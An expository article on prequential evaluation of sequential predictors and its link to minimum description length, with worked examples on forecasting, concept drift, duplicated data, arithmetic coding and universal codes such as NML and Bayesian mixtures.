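# Prequential evaluation of sequential predictors on changing data, and its link to minimum description length

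## Predict, score, then train: the prequential protocol

Prequential evaluation measures how well a learning system predicts a sequence of observations. The learner predicts each observation before seeing it, the evaluator scores the prediction, and the learner then trains on that observation. Statisticians developed the idea in the early 1980s, with daily weather forecasts as a standard example. Machine-learning researchers now use it for systems that learn from a stream of data, such as sensor readings or photographs in the order people uploaded them.

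The score depends only on the predictions and the outcomes, so it can be computed for any sequence, including one whose statistical behaviour changes halfway through. If the evaluator uses logarithmic loss, the total over the sequence is also the length of a code for the data. This links the method to the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which prefers the model that gives the shortest full description of the data.

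### The loop

At step $t$:

1. The learner receives the input $x_t$, if there is one.
2. It issues a probability distribution $p_t$ over the possible outcomes.
3. The outcome $y_t$ arrives.
4. The evaluator records the next-step log-loss, $-\log p_t(y_t)$.
5. The learner updates itself using $(x_t, y_t)$, and the loop starts again at $t+1$.

The score for the whole sequence is the sum of the losses from step 4, in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural (1 nat is about 1.443 bits). The loss is 0 if the learner gave probability 1 to what happened, 1 bit if it gave 1/2, about 10 bits if it gave 1/1000, and infinite if it gave 0, so a learner should never give probability 0 to anything that could happen.

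A simple learner can forecast rain from past counts by setting the probability of rain to (rainy days so far + 1) / (days so far + 2).

| Day | Forecast of rain | Weather | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | rain | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2/3 | rain | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3/4 | dry | 2.00 |
| 4 | 3/5 | rain | 0.74 |

The total is 4.32 bits, nearly half of it from the one dry day.

In step 5, the learner may take one small training step, retrain from scratch on everything so far, or revisit old examples any number of times. *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (Bornschein, Li and Hutter, 2022) explicitly gives its networks full access to earlier data. The only restriction is that nothing from step $t$ may influence the prediction for step $t$.

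The method depends on that restriction. Suppose someone labels eight different photographs "cat" or "dog" by tossing a coin, so there is nothing to learn. A memoriser stores every photograph it trains on, together with its label. It gives probability 1 to the stored label if it has trained on the photograph, and 1/2 to each label otherwise. When the steps run in the right order, each photograph is new to the memoriser when the evaluator scores it, so the total loss is 8 bits, the same as guessing. If the evaluator swaps steps 4 and 5, the memoriser has already stored each photograph by the time it is scored, and the total loss is 0 bits even though the labels are random.

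Updating before scoring also improves the scores of less blatant learners. The rain forecaster's total drops from 4.32 to 2.91 bits, though it is no better at predicting the weather. Dawid's lecture slides, *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, call the rule against this "No peeping". Neural networks usually train on batches of examples, so the evaluator has to score a whole batch before the network trains on any of it. Bornschein and colleagues follow the same order even for the single number that adjusts how confident their network's predictions are.

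### Dawid's principle

The statistician Philip Dawid introduced the term "prequential", a blend of "predictive" and "sequential", in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (Dawid, 1984), a paper for the Royal Statistical Society's 150th-anniversary issue. He later wrote a tutorial on the subject, *Prequential Analysis*, for the NIPS machine-learning conference.

Dawid's 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* was a forerunner of the prequential idea. It observes that a weather forecaster issues forecasts one day at a time, having seen all the days before, rather than announcing the whole year's forecasts on 31 December. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid*, an interview with Vovk and Shafer (2023), Dawid traced the paper to twice-yearly meetings between statisticians at University College London and senior physicians, where the talk had turned to probabilistic predictions. He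 then looked into meteorologists' work on scoring forecasts and thought it more sensible than what statisticians were doing. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* credits Dawid with the name "prequential" and points to related proposals by Hjorth in 1982 (under the label "forward validation") and by Rissanen, the founder of MDL, in 1984.

Dawid paired the method with the principle that a forecaster should be judged only by the forecasts actually made and the outcomes actually seen. Dawid and Vovk (1999), in *Prequential probability*, call this the weak prequential principle. Ordinary statistical criteria violate it, even though it sounds obvious.

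Two forecasters, A and B, both give rain a probability of 0.5 on Monday. It rains, and both say 0.8 for Tuesday. After a dry Monday, A would have said 0.2 and B would still have said 0.8. On Sunday night, therefore, A's probability of rain on Tuesday was 0.5 and B's was 0.8. A criterion that compares Tuesday's weather with these Sunday-night probabilities ranks A and B differently, although they issued identical forecasts, because of what they would have said after a dry Monday. Summed log-loss gives A and B the same score because it uses only the issued probabilities and the outcomes.

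Significance tests are harder to reconcile with the prequential principle. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the forecaster's model were true, so it depends on the entire model, including forecasts the forecaster never issued. Dawid and Vovk's strong prequential principle requires this dependence to disappear, at least in the long run. They show that many useful criteria satisfy it. For instance, if the outcomes follow the forecaster's probabilities, the average gap between forecast and outcome shrinks to zero with probability one, whatever those probabilities were.

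The principle deliberately discards information, so a forecaster who would have predicted very badly in a dry year is not penalized if the year was wet. This is appropriate for judging how well a model predicted this particular sequence, but it is a real gap for someone who wants to deploy the model elsewhere. A good record also doesn't show that one consistent model of the world lies behind the forecasts. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) states this limit for calibration, the agreement between announced probabilities and observed frequencies.

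In the interview, Dawid called the prequential principle "a rather vague principle" and doubted that it affected what anybody does, apart from Vovk, Shafer and perhaps a few others. He was probably underselling its influence, at least for the evaluation method, which data-stream researchers had already adopted, citing his 1984 paper. The theory seems to work neatly only when each forecast is for the next observation. When forecasts are issued daily for a week ahead, the results start to depend on assumptions about the process behind the data, and Dawid said he did not know how to handle that case.

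### Held-out testing and what it assumes

The usual way to evaluate a machine-learning model is held-out testing. The experimenter shuffles the data, sets part of it aside, trains on the rest, and measures the error on the held-out part. Cross-validation repeats this with a different part held out each time.

Both assume that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that every item comes from the same distribution. "Independent" means that someone who already knew that distribution could not predict some items any better by seeing others. Rolls of one die meet both conditions. Daily temperatures meet neither, because July differs from January and a warm day tends to follow a warm day. Dawid told Vovk and Shafer that 97% of work in statistics and machine learning still treats data as "a bag of exchangeable goodies", whose order carries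 no information, and he found this limiting and boring.

When the data are i.i.d., held-out testing is sound, because the test items are a fair sample of what comes next and shuffling does no harm. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, prove that on a stationary stream, one whose distribution stays fixed, held-out and prequential error both converge to the lowest error any classifier could reach. The proof covers learners whose error would approach that minimum given enough independent examples. On a finite stream, the prequential error is somewhat higher because the average still includes the barely trained learner's early mistakes. Averaging over a recent window or fading out old errors reduces this gap. Even on i.i.d. data, held-out error measures the finished model's performance, while prequential error measures performance over the whole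 course of learning.

Dawid argues for the prequential method even when the data have no natural order. In cross-validation, item 3 helps to predict item 50 in one round and item 50 helps to predict item 3 in another, so each item's score depends on the other item. In a prequential run, earlier items help to predict later ones, but never the reverse. The argument seems right, but with unordered data, a different shuffle gives a different total score.

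### When the source changes

A stream can stop being identically distributed in several ways, which differ partly in what changes. Consider a spam filter, where the input is a message and the outcome is "spam" or "genuine". In what researchers usually call covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the outcome stays the same. For example, more messages arrive in Spanish, but the same messages are spam as before. In concept drift, the relation itself changes. Notices about a waiting parcel used to be mostly genuine, and now the same words mostly come from fraudsters. Covariate shift can still cause errors, since a filter with little training on Spanish may do badly on Spanish messages even though nothing it learned has become false.

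Changes also differ in timing. An abrupt change happens at a single moment, called a change point, and old examples may become misleading immediately. When change is gradual, they become outdated slowly. When change recurs, as with seasons or weekends, old examples can become useful again, and a learner that has discarded them must relearn the same pattern each time.

Sometimes the learner causes the change. A recommendation system affects what people see, which affects what they click and therefore the system's future data. Lu (2026), in *One Probability, Two Roles*, argues that i.i.d. sampling normally also lets people check probabilities by repetition. Once distributions drift or a system shapes its own data, someone has to specify what counts as a repetition and what stays fixed across repetitions.

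Held-out testing has the same problem in practice. Suppose the input on each of 100 days is a coin toss. The outcome equals the input for the first 50 days and is the opposite from day 51 on, so the coin determines the outcome every day. If the days are shuffled, with 80 used for training and 20 for testing, a model that sees only the coin finds the two rules about equally often in its training set. It does no better than guessing, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the coin is useless. A learner that went through the days in order, always applying the previous day's rule, would have guessed on day 1, been wrong on day 51 and been right on the other 98 days.

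If the model also receives the day number, the held-out error falls almost to zero, because the training set contains days just before and just after nearly every test day. But no forecaster on the morning of day 51 could have known about the switch. The shuffled test here measures how well a model fills in missing days from a period that is already over, which is a legitimate task but not forecasting.

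If we split the stream by date instead, the test score depends on where the training set starts. Days 1 to 80 contain 50 days of the old rule and 30 of the new, so a coin-only model trained on them learns the old rule and is wrong on all of the last 20 days. If training starts at day 31, the training set contains 20 days of the old rule and 30 of the new, so the model learns the new rule and is right on all of the last 20 days.

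Bornschein and colleagues argue that there is no clearly defined way to divide a single concrete sequence into training and test sets, and that any particular split already assumes something about what the two parts share. Their large real-world example is a collection of about 39 million images, in the order people took them, where the task is to predict the location. Conventional training that treats the images as i.i.d. ends with a held-out error of 80 to 90 per cent. Predicting where a photograph was taken is hard in any case, so that figure alone does not show how much of the error comes from the changing distribution.

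### Duplicates

Data can also violate the independence assumption without changing over time. Bornschein and colleagues give the example of a photo collection that contains at least three copies of every photo, as a collection scraped from the web easily could.

Suppose a dataset contains three copies each of 1,000 distinct photographs, with ten equally common labels, and the experimenter holds out a random 10% of the 3,000 images for testing. Both other copies of a test photograph also land in the test set about 1% of the time, so about 99% of test photographs have at least one copy in the training set. The memoriser from the coin-toss example, adapted to ten labels, would score about 99% on this test but 10% on newly taken photographs.

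When the same 3,000 items arrive as a stream, the memoriser has no stored copy of a photograph the first time it appears. It loses log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, at each of the 1,000 first occurrences and nothing on the repeats, about 3,320 bits in all. A classifier that recognises what is in the pictures and loses half a bit on each new one totals 500 bits, although the two score almost the same on the held-out test.

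The obvious remedy, removing duplicates beforehand, is difficult in practice. Bornschein and colleagues recall that the developers of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, found some of the overlap between their training and test data only after training, when retraining was too expensive. They also doubt that the problem can be cleanly defined, since it is unclear how much of a training document a test document may quote before it counts as a copy.

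They conclude that contamination is no problem for prequential MDL. That holds for the total, which includes the full code length of every first occurrence, but it is less true of averages. Over the whole stream, the memoriser gets 2,000 repeats and about 100 of the new photographs right, an accuracy of 70%, although it can recognise only photographs it has already seen. Its accuracy on first occurrences alone is 10%.

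## Why the summed next-step log-loss is a code length

The rain forecaster's four losses added up to 4.32 bits. Someone who knows the forecasting rule could send those four days of weather in a message of about that length to a friend who also knows the rule. For any learner that issues probabilities and any sequence of outcomes, the summed loss and the message length differ by at most a bit or two of rounding.

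### One probability for the whole sequence

With 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day, the weather was 1, 1, 0, 1. The forecaster used Laplace's rule, which sets the probability of a 1 to (ones so far + 1) / (items so far + 2). It gave the four actual outcomes probabilities 1/2, 2/3, 1/4 and 3/5.

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a sequence is the product of each item's probability given the items before it:

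$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p_t(y_t)$$

Each forecast $p_t$ may depend on everything before step $t$. For the four days the product is 1/20. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which is the prequential score:

$$-\log_2 P(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}-\log_2 p_t(y_t)$$

With $P=1/20$, this is $\log_2 20$, or 4.32 bits.

As Grünwald points out, any rule for issuing next-step forecasts defines a probability for every possible sequence. Textbooks usually go the other way, starting with $P$ and splitting it into next-step probabilities. Laplace's rule gives 1/5 to each of the two four-day sequences that never change, 1/20 to each of the eight with one or three wet days, and 1/30 to each of the six with two. These probabilities add up to 1, even though the rule only forecasts one day at a time.

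The summed loss is no longer a code length if the forecaster updates on each outcome before scoring it. Doing so lowered the total to 2.91 bits, which corresponds to a "probability" of 2/15 for the sequence. The same figures for all 16 sequences add up to 7/3, so they can't be probabilities.

### Kraft's inequality

A code gives each possible sequence its own string of bits, called a codeword. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver always knows where each one ends. The codewords 0, 10 and 11 form a prefix code, but 0, 10 and 01 don't, because a receiver who reads 0 can't tell whether the codeword is complete.

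The lengths $L(y)$ of the codewords in any prefix code satisfy Kraft's inequality:

$$\sum_y 2^{-L(y)}\le 1$$

An endless sequence of fair coin tosses, written as bits, begins with a given codeword of length $L$ with probability $2^{-L}$. In a prefix code, no codeword is the start of another, so the sequence can begin with at most one codeword and these probabilities add up to at most 1. Conversely, for any whole-number lengths that satisfy this inequality, there is a prefix code with those lengths.

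Let $L(y)$ be $-\log_2 P(y)$, rounded up. Then $2^{-L(y)}$ is at most $P(y)$, so these terms sum to at most 1 and a prefix code with lengths $L(y)$ exists. Conversely, the numbers $2^{-L(y)}$ from any prefix code behave like probabilities, except that they may add up to less than 1. Koolen and de Rooij (2013) therefore use "prediction strategy" and "code" interchangeably in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*. No prefix code corresponds to the peeking forecaster's 2.91 bits, because its figures add up to 7/3, which violates Kraft's inequality.

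The sender and receiver have to fix the code before the data arrive. Otherwise, as Grünwald notes, they could choose a code that gives the observed sequence the codeword "1". A code fixed in advance can give short codewords to only a few sequences. If the data are fair coin tosses, the chance of saving more than 20 bits is less than one in a million, whatever the code. For the same reason, a learner that predicts each label before seeing it can do much better than 8 bits on eight coin-toss labels only by luck.

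### Arithmetic coding

Kraft's inequality shows that a code exists, but there are too many possible sequences of 60,000 labels to write down a codeword for each. Coding the labels one at a time avoids this problem but wastes bits. If a learner gives probability 0.99 to the correct label 1,000 times in a row, its total log-loss is 14.5 bits, but a separate codeword for each label takes at least 1 bit, or 1,000 bits in all.

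Arithmetic coding, which dates from the 1970s, avoids both problems. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, describe the procedure. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the forecast for the first item. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual outcome, divides that part according to the next forecast, and so on. For 1, 1, 0, 1 under Laplace's rule, with the lower part always standing for 0, it works like this:

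| Item | Interval before | Dividing point | Outcome | Interval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.667 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.667 to 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.667 to 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.667 to 0.75 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 to 0.75 |

The final interval has width 0.05, which is the sequence's probability, 1/20. The encoder then finds a short string of bits such that every binary fraction starting with those bits lies in the interval. Binary fractions that begin 0.10111 run from 0.71875 to 0.75, which is inside the interval, so the message is 10111, five bits long.

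The decoder reads 10111 as 0.71875 and retraces the encoder's steps. The number is above 0.5, so the first item is 1. The decoder feeds that 1 into Laplace's rule and gets the next dividing point, 0.667. The number is above that too, so the second item is 1. The next two dividing points are 0.75 and 0.7. The number is below the first and above the second, so the last two items are 0 and 1. The decoder can compute each dividing point because it has already recovered all the earlier items. It must also know when to stop, so the sender has to include the length or an end marker unless the decoder already knows the length.

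Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) explain in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* that the codeword for any sequence is at most 2 bits longer than $-\log_2 P$. That overhead applies once per sequence, so the 1,000 labels above would take at most 16 bits. Computers store the interval's ends with limited precision, which adds a little more, but Delétang and colleagues consider the extra length negligible with 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic.

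Turning a compressor into a forecaster is harder than the reverse, because a compressor gives lengths for whole sequences and a next-step probability requires a sum over all possible continuations. Mazor and colleagues prove that an efficient conversion exists if the compressor preserves order, meaning that inputs in alphabetical order get codewords in alphabetical order. Without that condition, they construct data that has a perfect, fast compressor but that every fast next-step forecaster predicts badly. This construction assumes that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), as most cryptographers believe. Prequential evaluation uses only the easier conversion, from forecasts to code lengths.

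### A sender and a receiver with identical models

With Laplace's rule the receiver can obviously reproduce the forecasts. It is less obvious with a neural network, whose weights may take up far more space than the data. The usual way to explain it involves a sender, Alice, who has the inputs and the labels, and a receiver, Bob, who has only the inputs. According to Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, they have to share the network's architecture, its initial weights, and the training algorithm with all its settings. They then repeat four steps:

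1. Alice and Bob each run their copy of the network on the next input and get the same probabilities for its label.
2. Alice encodes the true label with those probabilities and sends the bits.
3. Bob decodes the label.
4. Both train their copies on the newly labelled example, in exactly the same way.

Alice never sends the network's weights, which for a large model could take billions of bits (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, 2026). Once Bob has all the labels, he can run the last round of training himself and get the final network without receiving any more bits (*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, 2026).

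Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared such codes on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Sending the labels with no model takes 199,000 bits, or 3.32 bits each. Sending a trained network's weights first, at 32 bits per weight, would take more than 8.6 million bits before any labels are sent. The prequential code took 4,100 bits, about 0.07 bits per label. Blier and Ollivier picked the network and settings that gave the shortest code, so Alice would also have to tell Bob which ones she used. This would add little to the total, since naming one option out of a thousand takes only 10 bits.

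Bob's copy must match Alice's exactly. If training involves randomness, both need the same random seed, as *A Machine Learning Perspective on Predictive Coding with PAQ* (2011) explains. Even a tiny difference in a probability could move a dividing point past the encoded number. Bob would then decode a wrong label, train on it, and probably get nonsense after that. An evaluator doesn't have to worry about this, because MDL uses only the lengths, so the evaluator can add up the losses without building the encoder.

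The code length excludes anything Alice and Bob share beforehand, so if they start with a pretrained network, it leaves out the network's parameters. Delétang and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size. When they counted the model's parameters as part of the message, the message was about 14 times the size of the original text. The 8.9% is a fair measure of how well Llama 2 predicts Wikipedia, but we can infer little from it about how much the model would have had to learn from that gigabyte alone.

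The code length doesn't include the inputs either, which seems reasonable for a classifier. Yang and colleagues treat them as shared side information because the aim is to learn how labels depend on inputs. If Alice had to send the images too, the pixels would make up most of the message, since an uncompressed MNIST image takes 6,272 bits.

In the story, however, Bob has all the inputs from the start, so he and Alice could study the later, unlabelled images before coding the first label. The result would be a valid code for the labels but not a prequential forecast, because a forecaster working through a stream hasn't seen future inputs. When the inputs are drifting, seeing them early could be a real advantage. A prequential score for a stream should therefore let the learner use only the inputs that have already arrived.

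### The same total from a Bayesian mixture

Laplace's rule looks like a simple trick for avoiding zero probabilities, but it is also what a Bayesian would forecast under a particular prior. Suppose the data are tosses of a coin with an unknown probability $\theta$ of landing 1, and every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible beforehand. For a known $\theta$, the probability of 1, 1, 0, 1 is $\theta^3(1-\theta)$. Averaging over all values of $\theta$ gives

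$$\int_0^1\theta^3(1-\theta)\,d\theta=\frac14-\frac15=\frac1{20}$$

This average is the marginal likelihood, which Bayesian statisticians use to compare models. It equals the product of the four forecasts because a Bayesian's forecast for the next item is the marginal likelihood of the sequence with that item, divided by the marginal likelihood without it. When we multiply the forecasts, everything cancels except the last numerator. So for any Bayesian learner that predicts this way, whatever its model and prior, the summed next-step log-loss is minus the log of the marginal likelihood.

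A model that treats the coin as fair gives the four-day sequence probability 1/16, or a code length of 4 bits, which is 0.32 bits shorter than the uniform mixture's. Four days are too few for learning the coin's bias to shorten the code. How soon it does so depends on the mixture's regret, which is its extra code length relative to the best $\theta$ chosen in hindsight.

With this model the order of the items doesn't affect the total. For 0, 1, 1, 1 the four losses are 1, 1.58, 1 and 0.74 bits, which again add up to 4.32. This generally isn't guaranteed for a neural network trained by gradient descent. Some simple rules also fail to give a usable code. A forecaster who uses raw frequencies, without Laplace's extra counts, gives a third 1 probability 1 after 1, 1. The interval for 0 then has zero width, so if a 0 comes next, no finite message can encode the sequence.

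### The excess over the true process

Suppose the outcomes come from some process with joint distribution $P^*$, and let $p^*_t$ be its distribution for the next outcome given everything so far. Its probabilities may jump, drift or depend on the entire past. Someone who knew $P^*$ could use it to code the data. The learner's excess over that code on a particular sequence is, by the chain rule applied to both,

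$$\log_2\frac{P^*(y_1,\dots,y_n)}{P(y_1,\dots,y_n)}=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{p^*_t(y_t)}{p_t(y_t)}$$

To find the expected excess, take one step at a time. Once we fix the past up to step $t$, both the learner's forecast and the true distribution are fixed too. The average of the $t$-th term over the possible next outcomes is

$$\sum_y p^*_t(y)\log_2\frac{p^*_t(y)}{p_t(y)}=\mathrm{KL}(p^*_t\,\|\,p_t)$$

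This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the issued one. Averaging over possible pasts and adding up the steps gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{excess code length}\big]=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p^*_t\,\|\,p_t)\big]$$

The derivation does not compare the process at different times, so the process need not be stationary. Ryabko (2016), in *Things Bayes can't do*, states the identity for an unknown source whose outcomes may depend on each other in any way. *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction* (2026) uses the same step-by-step sum for a source whose entire history can affect the next outcome.

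Suppose a coin lands 1 with probability 0.8 for 100 tosses and with probability 0.2 for the next 100. Someone who knew these probabilities and when they changed would still need about 144 bits on average to encode the tosses. A forecaster who always says 0.8 has no expected excess over this before the change and 1.2 bits per toss after it, or 120 bits in all. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has an expected excess of 0.28 bits per toss throughout, or about 56 bits in all, and so has the shorter expected code length even though 0.5 is never the coin's true probability.

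In real applications nobody knows $P^*$, so nobody can compute the 144 bits. But they are the same for both forecasters and cancel when we subtract one total from the other. The expected difference between the totals therefore equals the difference between the forecasters' summed divergences from $P^*$. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) states this as a theorem. This is a strong reason to use the score for comparisons, but the cancellation requires both forecasters to face the same process. A recommendation system that influences its own data can end up with an easier stream than its rival.

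The identity concerns averages, so on a particular sequence the learner's code can be shorter than the true process's code by luck. Averaged over the true process, the ratio $P/P^*$ is at most 1, so the chance that the learner's code is at least $k$ bits shorter is at most $2^{-k}$. For 10 bits, that is less than one in a thousand. Like the identity, this bound doesn't require stationarity.

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so a forecaster minimises expected log-loss at each step by reporting the probabilities they believe. Someone who thinks rain has probability 0.8 expects to lose 0.72 bits by reporting 0.8, 0.85 bits by hedging at 0.6, and 1.34 bits by exaggerating to 0.99.

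### What accuracy and squared error lose

Accuracy counts how often the outcome with the highest forecast probability occurs, so it treats a 0.51 and a 0.99 chance of rain as the same forecast. Suppose two forecasters each pick the right one of two outcomes on 90 days out of 100, so both have 90% accuracy. One always gives its pick 0.9 and totals 47 bits. The other always gives its pick 0.999 and totals 99.8 bits, because each of its ten mistakes adds about 10 bits. Forecasting 0.5 every day would total 100 bits. We can still compute a code length for a classifier that outputs only labels by applying Laplace's rule to its record of right and wrong answers. With 90 right out of 100, the total is 50.6 bits.

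Under log-loss, a learner can also, in principle, catch up faster with a strategy that knows the true process. Frey, Manton and Zhu (2026), in *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds*, note that the learner's average excess loss per step can shrink in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of steps, for sequences that need not be independent or identically distributed. For bounded losses in general, which include classification error, the best rate they know of is $1/\sqrt{T}$. After 10,000 steps, these rates are 1/10,000 and 1/100, up to constants.

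Squared error is a stronger alternative to log-loss. If the true probability of rain is $p$ and the forecast is $q$, the expected excess squared error is $(q-p)^2$, so forecasting the true probability is again optimal, and the excesses add up over any process just as the divergences do. Squared error falls short mostly on rare events. If an event has a 1% chance at each step, forecasts of 2% and 0.01% have almost the same expected excess squared error, about 0.0001 each. Under log-loss the excesses are 0.0045 and 0.052 bits, so the 0.01% forecast does nearly twelve times worse. Whether this sensitivity is desirable depends on the application, since it also lets a single surprise produce a large spike in log-loss.

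Summed squared error is also not a code length. Laplace's rule gives the sequences 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1, 1 the same probability, 1/20, but its summed squared error is 1.08 on the first and 1.10 on the second. Suppose the loss depends only on the probability given to what happened, and scoring two days together must give the same total as scoring them one by one. Then the loss for a probability $ab$ must equal the loss for $a$ plus the loss for $b$, and the only continuous functions with this property are multiples of the logarithm.

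For numeric outcomes such as temperatures, squared error is a restricted form of log-loss. If the forecast is a bell curve with a fixed width, its log-loss is the squared distance between the outcome and the curve's centre times a constant, plus another constant. Squared error ignores the width, so a forecaster gets no credit for knowing that tomorrow is harder to predict than today. A message can't contain a temperature to infinitely many decimal places, so the sender and receiver must agree on a precision before the code length is defined. If the precision is fine enough, it adds nearly the same amount to every forecaster's total and barely affects the differences between them.

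## How a prequential code charges for model complexity

A coin with an adjustable bias fits any record of wet and dry days at least as well as a fair coin does. But on the record 1, 1, 0, 1, the code that had to learn the bias took 4.32 bits, while the fair coin's code took 4. Under the MDL principle, differences like this determine when extra flexibility is worth having.

### Rissanen's principle

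Jorma Rissanen stated the principle in 1978, in a paper called *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*. Among the hypotheses under consideration, we should choose the hypothesis $H$ that minimises

$$L(H)+L(D\mid H)$$

$L(H)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, and $L(D\mid H)$ is the number needed to describe the data with the hypothesis's help. If the hypothesis is a probability distribution, $L(D\mid H)$ is $-\log_2 P(D\mid H)$. Grünwald illustrates this with curve fitting. A polynomial with enough terms passes exactly through any set of points, but the receiver needs one coefficient for every point. A straight line takes only two coefficients, but the sender may have to describe large errors. The shortest total usually lies in between.

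The MDL principle doesn't assume that any of the hypotheses is true. In his foreword to Grünwald (2007), *The Minimum Description Length Principle*, Rissanen admits that many people find it unpalatable to stop looking for a "true" mechanism behind the data. I think this is easier to accept for changing data, since there may be no single fixed mechanism to find.

The weak point of the 1978 version is $L(H)$. The same hypothesis can have a long description in one code and a short one in another, so an arbitrary choice of code can decide which hypothesis the method selects. Researchers therefore moved to universal codes. A universal code is a single code for a whole model class, such as coins of every bias, that encodes every sequence in nearly as few bits as the best member of the class chosen in hindsight.

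### Four codes for one model class

For 1, 1, 0, 1, the best coin in hindsight has a 3/4 chance of landing 1 and needs 3.25 bits. If each of the 16 four-day sequences gets the probability that its own best coin assigns it, the probabilities add up to 3.22, which violates Kraft's inequality just as the peeking forecaster's figures did. Every usable code therefore needs more bits than the best coin on some sequences, which means it has positive regret on them. *Minimum Description Length Model Selection* (De Rooij, 2008) works through four standard constructions on the coin.

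A two-part code sends a parameter value and then the data, encoded with that value. The observed frequency over four days must be 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1. Naming one of these five takes $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits, which brings the total to 5.57 bits. The sender and receiver must agree on the list beforehand, and the sender has to see all the data before sending anything. The code also wastes codewords, such as the one for "1/4, then 1, 1, 0, 1", which the sender would never use because 3/4 gives a shorter message.

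A Bayesian mixture code sends only the data, encoded with a weighted average of all the members' probabilities. The sender and receiver must agree on the weights, called the prior. With the uniform prior, the mixture is the 4.32-bit code from Laplace's rule. A mixture code is never longer than the two-part code with the same weights, because a sum of probabilities is at least as large as its largest term. With equal weights on the five values above, the mixture code takes 4.80 bits and the two-part code takes 5.57. The mixture code's drawback is that the average is hard to compute for most model classes.

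The normalised maximum likelihood (NML) code divides each of the best-fit probabilities, which added up to 3.22, by 3.22, so that they add up to 1 and define a code. Its regret is $\log_2 3.22$, or 1.69 bits, on every sequence, and it encodes 1, 1, 0, 1 in 4.93 bits. No other code has a smaller worst-case regret. Any different code must give at least one sequence a lower probability than NML does, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, and its regret on that sequence exceeds 1.69 bits.

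To use NML, the sender and receiver must know the sequence length in advance and add up the best-fit probabilities of all sequences of that length. For the coin, this sum has only $n+1$ distinct terms, but for most classes it is infeasible to compute. For some simple classes, such as normal distributions with an unknown mean, the sum is infinite. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) describes the usual remedy, a "luckiness function" that favours some parameter values in advance.

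The plug-in code forecasts each item with the parameter estimated from the earlier items. The sender transmits only the data, but the sender and receiver must agree on the estimation rule beforehand, including its first forecast. This code usually needs the least computation of the four. Laplace's rule is both a plug-in code and a mixture, since it uses a single estimate of the bias at each step. Grünwald and Roos point out that this exact match is special to coins and dice. For other model classes the two codes differ, which matters when the class is wrong.

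The table also includes a plug-in code that adds half a count to each outcome instead of a whole one.

| Code | What the sender sends | What both sides must know | Bits on 1, 1, 0, 1 | Largest regret on any four-day sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part, five values | Parameter, then data | List of values and its code | 5.57 | 2.32 |
| Mixture, uniform prior | Data | Prior | 4.32 | 2.32 |
| NML | Data | Sequence length | 4.93 | 1.69 |
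| Plug-in, half counts | Data | Estimation rule | 4.68 | 1.87 |

The uniform mixture gives a shorter code than NML on 14 of the 16 sequences and a longer one only on the two that never change. NML protects against those two by accepting longer codes on the rest. The half-count rule gives most of the same protection without needing the sequence length or the sum over all sequences.

### Where (k/2) log n comes from

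Suppose we send a record of 10,000 days, about half of them wet, with a two-part code. Specifying a parameter value from a coarse list takes few bits, but the list may contain no value close to the observed frequency of wet days. A finer list is more likely to contain a close value, but specifying a value from it takes more bits.

| Spacing of the list | Bits to name a value | Most bits lost on the data | Total extra bits |
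|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 72 | 76 |
| 0.01 | 6.7 | 0.7 | 7.4 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.007 | 10.0 |
| 0.0001 | 13.3 | 0 | 13.3 |

The best of these spacings is 0.01, which is $1/\sqrt{n}$. An error of $\delta$ in the parameter costs about $n\delta^2/(2\theta(1-\theta))$ nats over the whole record, so errors much smaller than $1/\sqrt n$ hardly matter and larger ones soon become expensive. A list with that spacing has about $\sqrt n$ values, and naming one of them takes $\log_2\sqrt n$ bits, or $\tfrac12\log_2 n$. With $k$ parameters the sender does this $k$ times. As Roos, in *Minimum Description Length Principle*, explains, Rissanen showed that precision of this order is optimal, which gives the total

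$$L(y_1,\dots,y_n)\approx -\log P_{\hat\theta}(y_1,\dots,y_n)+\frac{k}{2}\log n$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the best fit in hindsight.

The other three codes have the same leading term, although only the two-part code sends a parameter. For the uniform mixture, the exact regret on a record in which half the days are wet is 3.0 bits for 100 days, 6.3 bits for 10,000 and 9.6 bits for a million, so the regret per day quickly becomes negligible.

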